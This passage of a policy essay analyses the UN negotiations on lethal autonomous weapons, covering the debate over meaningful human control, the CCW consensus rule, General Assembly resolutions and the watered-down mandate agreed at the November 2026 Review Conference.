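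The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described to Reuters the opposing view that humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines, so new rules must close the gap in accountability. Stop Killer Robots likewise argues that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The gap is easy to exaggerate, because a commander who recklessly releases a weapon is still responsible for the result. The argument is most convincing when a weapon does something its user could not reasonably have foreseen, since the user is then hard to blame. The ICRC adds that these weapons could end up with police forces, whose use of force falls under stricter human rights rules. Devoto has no recorded reply to the legal objection.

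Critics can also call the standard too vague to enforce. In September 2025 delegations were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Governments can endorse human control and still disagree about what rules should follow from it. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Argentina called meaningful human control an essential condition but wanted to avoid "general or premature regulations" that might restrict defensive technology.

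Docherty's list is the best answer, because an army can check whether a weapon has a time limit or an off switch. But the limits would have to vary, since ten minutes may be too long over a market and needlessly short at sea. The GGE's final report also left out some of what would make the standard precise. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it affirms the need for human control and judgement but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

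The last objection, which the coalition's youth network raised, concerns officers who merely approve what a machine proposes. Radio Santa Fe's *La ONU alerta sobre el riesgo de una guerra dirigida por máquinas* (2026) reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI now plays a part in almost every stage of military operations, so fully autonomous weapons are only part of the danger. Ramos-Zaga (2025) goes further in *Insuficiencia estructural del control humano significativo en armas autónomas*, arguing that meaningful human control is structurally insufficient as a standard.

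The coalition can reply by pointing to its emphasis on functional understanding. An officer who does not know why the software proposed a target, or has no time to check, is not exercising *meaningful* control, even if the officer approves each strike. Devoto can give the same answer, because she asks for meaningful control over the selection of targets and not just for a person's presence. But outsiders would find such control very hard to verify. Software could record how long an officer studied each proposal and how many the officer rejected, but the army would hold those records.

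## Why a binding treaty, and what happens when consensus blocks it?

Devoto wants a treaty like the laser protocol, which binds the states that join it. A government could accept her standard of human control but prefer to promise it in a voluntary declaration. In the remarks that Télam and La Marea published, she neither explains why voluntary rules would be too weak nor criticises the consensus rule, but her coalition does both.

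### What a treaty adds

A state that ratifies a treaty takes on obligations to the other members and usually has to change its own law to meet them. The 1997 landmine treaty, for example, requires members to punish violations, destroy their stockpiles within four years and report every year on their compliance. A treaty on autonomous weapons with similar terms would give Argentine prosecutors an offence to charge and Congress a standard for questioning the defence ministry. Argentina's constitution also ranks ratified treaties above ordinary laws, so a later government that wanted to drop the rules would have to leave the treaty openly rather than pass a statute.

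Treaties can also put pressure on states that never join, because members stop buying the weapon and investors start to see it as a liability. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, ended production, citing weak orders and the political climate, although the United States had never joined the 2008 treaty banning them. The treaty was probably one cause among several, and it did not stop the US government from sending Ukraine cluster munitions from its stocks in 2023.

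### The case for voluntary rules

In 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven voluntary guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use, but they don't ban anything or specify how much control a person must have.

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not Russia or China. Governments that endorse it agree to test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Campaigners want some of the same safeguards. The declaration also covers software that only recommends targets, which a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not. But it does not ban any weapons, and a government can abandon it without giving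 notice.

The United States defended the voluntary approach in a working paper of 4 November 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The United States argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

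The American timetable weakens the point about speed, because it allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version. Governments that wanted a protocol proposed to draft one in a year or two, though ratification would take more time. The point about revision is better, but states can amend treaties too, as the CCW states did with their mines protocol in 1996.

Stop Killer Robots rejects the voluntary option. It called a mandate to produce anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold works for Lex International, which also campaigns for a treaty.

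### How the consensus rule has worked since 2014

The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. On autonomous weapons, the states have moved forward by changing their experts' mandate a few words at a time. The 2013 mandate was only "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised, and it led to three informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2021 the states asked the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). None of these mandates authorised treaty negotiations.

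La Marea blames the large arms-producing powers. It describes the United States, Israel, China and the United Kingdom as especially reluctant to agree to a ban, and Russia as opposed to any regulation. These descriptions are the journalist's. Devoto comments in the article on the motives of the resisting states, saying that those resisting most have invested most, but she names no country. Under majority rule, other states could have outvoted them.

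A government can also use the consensus rule to stop a meeting before it reaches autonomous weapons. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other states restricted observers' participation. The delegations therefore met informally.

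One advantage of consensus is that other governments can hold Russia and the United States to the 2019 principles, because both accepted them. A majority vote would not have made this possible. But the principles contain only what both countries could accept.

### The turn to the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty took the subject to the General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. In its first resolution on it, 78/241 of December 2023, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 with 166 votes in favour, which led to two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025. States outside the CCW could take part on equal terms, but the meeting had no power to adopt rules.

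The UN General Assembly then began using its resolutions to press the CCW's parties directly. In December 2025 it called on them to finish their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further, voting 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

The 163 votes in favor can't all be counted as support for a treaty, since an "instrument" can be non-binding. The opposition was also more powerful than in 2023. Russia and Belarus voted against again, this time joined by the United States, Israel and North Korea, and China abstained. The Assembly could show how isolated the objectors were, but it was also returning the question to a forum where two of the five, Russia and the United States, had each shown they would use their veto.

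### The expert group's text of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. The report includes the limits on targets, time and area that Docherty had listed three days earlier. Under the report, states should also keep these weapons under responsible human command and guard against biased data and automation bias.

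Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch. The revised text dropped references to the design and development of weapons and to ethical considerations. It also covered only humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, instead of international law as a whole. Both changes matter for Devoto's case because her main objection to these weapons is ethical, and a text limited to humanitarian law does little about their use by police.

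According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross complained that the group had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict and had mostly confirmed general principles. A proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, as did many governments by then.

Campaigners' counts of these governments are easy to confuse:

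- **76 states** had said by 4 September that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the coalition's monitoring project. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Some had not explicitly said that the result should be binding.
- **98 states** backed a legally binding instrument by the midpoint of the November conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026) attributes the same number to observers of the talks.
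- **130 states** had expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since the monitoring began.

The 76 governments agreed to start from a particular text, while the 98 supported a particular kind of result, so the rise does not mean that 22 more governments changed their minds in two months. The 76 had also endorsed versions of the text from before the final cuts.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

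The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *El intento de la ONU de regular los "robots asesinos"* (Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to the participation of observers, particularly the European Union, and the states again had to talk informally. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

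Governments had brought three incompatible plans for the next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama backed the fastest one. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had offered a slower version in October.

| Plan | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
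| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Final agreement | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Schialer's plan had a clear majority behind it early in the week. By Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions through Friday night. They first gave up the firm commitment to a protocol and accepted an instrument that would mix binding rules with voluntary ones, though states would still presume that it was to be a protocol. Later they gave up that presumption too.

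At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. Delegates murmured that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the states had agreed to replace "negotiate" with "elaborate" and remove the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

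According to 日本時事新聞, the final document requires the GGE to produce, by consensus, an instrument that specifies which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should carry them out. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its report to the 2028 meeting, it must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The next session begins on 1 March 2027.

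Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that the states had agreed to begin developing an international instrument and should do so within two years, according to Teletica's *Países abren la vía a un pacto de regulación mundial* (2026). He expected the talks to establish which weapons humanitarian law may prohibit and which it may regulate. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" in a release quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more guarded, telling the Associated Press that the glass was half full or half empty.

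Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and said it did not really open the way to a binding instrument. Nicole van Rooijen, the coalition's director, warned that delay endangered civilians. Neither news agency's report quotes Devoto or SEHLAC, and the coalition's reaction should not be taken as theirs.

The word "elaborate" probably matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, while the Geneva mandate leaves the goal open, so dropping "protocol" was the greater loss.

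Thöni is right that the states have moved, since their experts will now draft an instrument rather than just its elements. The United States also did not get everything it wanted, because its plan would have ruled out a binding result and taken longer. But the coalition's reading is closer to the likely outcome. The GGE must agree by consensus on the text and on the recommendation about its legal form, and the CCW states must then adopt a protocol by consensus. Russia or the United States could block the process at any of these stages.

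### Could other states make the treaty without them?

Stop Killer Robots had prepared for failure. In August 2026, the coalition told governments in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum. It pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party can propose a new protocol to the Secretary-General. If a majority of the parties agrees (at least 65 of 128), the UN must convene a conference open to all states.

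Seventy parties had already said they were ready to negotiate, which in principle is enough votes to convene such a conference. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. The objectors could therefore still claim a veto over any protocol, even if they lost the vote to begin negotiations.

When one or more states block a treaty at a conference that works by consensus, its supporters can take it to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at such a conference. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Devoto had worked on the campaign for that treaty, according to UNLIREC.

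Governments can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as they did over landmines. In 1996 the CCW states tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they had a treaty ready to sign in December 1997. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007, which produced a treaty the next year. Governments that opposed the bans could not block either treaty by staying away.

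The usual objection is that such a treaty would lack the states whose weapons matter most. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the one on cluster munitions. Japan made this argument in a 2024 submission to the UN, asking for "effective rules" that include the countries with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 supports that position because a protocol without those powers would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'.

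The objection is stronger now that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the landmine treaty out of fear of Russia, which never joined. Stigma evidently does less to restrain a government that expects an invasion by an army that ignores the ban. It may do even less to restrain the use of autonomous weapons, because a software setting is less obvious evidence of a violation than a buried mine.

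However, the objection also applies to the CCW route. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let one pass and never join. Consensus therefore gives Russia a veto over rules for other countries. Keeping the major powers in the talks justifies the consensus rule only if they eventually accept limits, or if a text they helped to write influences them even without their joining. Twelve years of talks have produced little sign that they will accept limits.

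Powers that stay out at first can also join later, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020. Meanwhile, members could refuse to buy, sell or host the prohibited weapons. In Latin America, that would mainly restrict what armies and police forces can buy. Governments there would give up much less than Poland or Japan would, but the restrictions would also have little effect on the arms race between the large powers.

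It is uncertain how many governments would leave the CCW. The 47 countries behind Brazil's joint statement in September 2026 said they wanted negotiations "within the CCW", and Argentina has insisted on the same forum. The new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. The counts of 76 and 98 measure support for negotiating or for a treaty, but a government counted in both may still be unwilling to go ahead without the United States and Russia.
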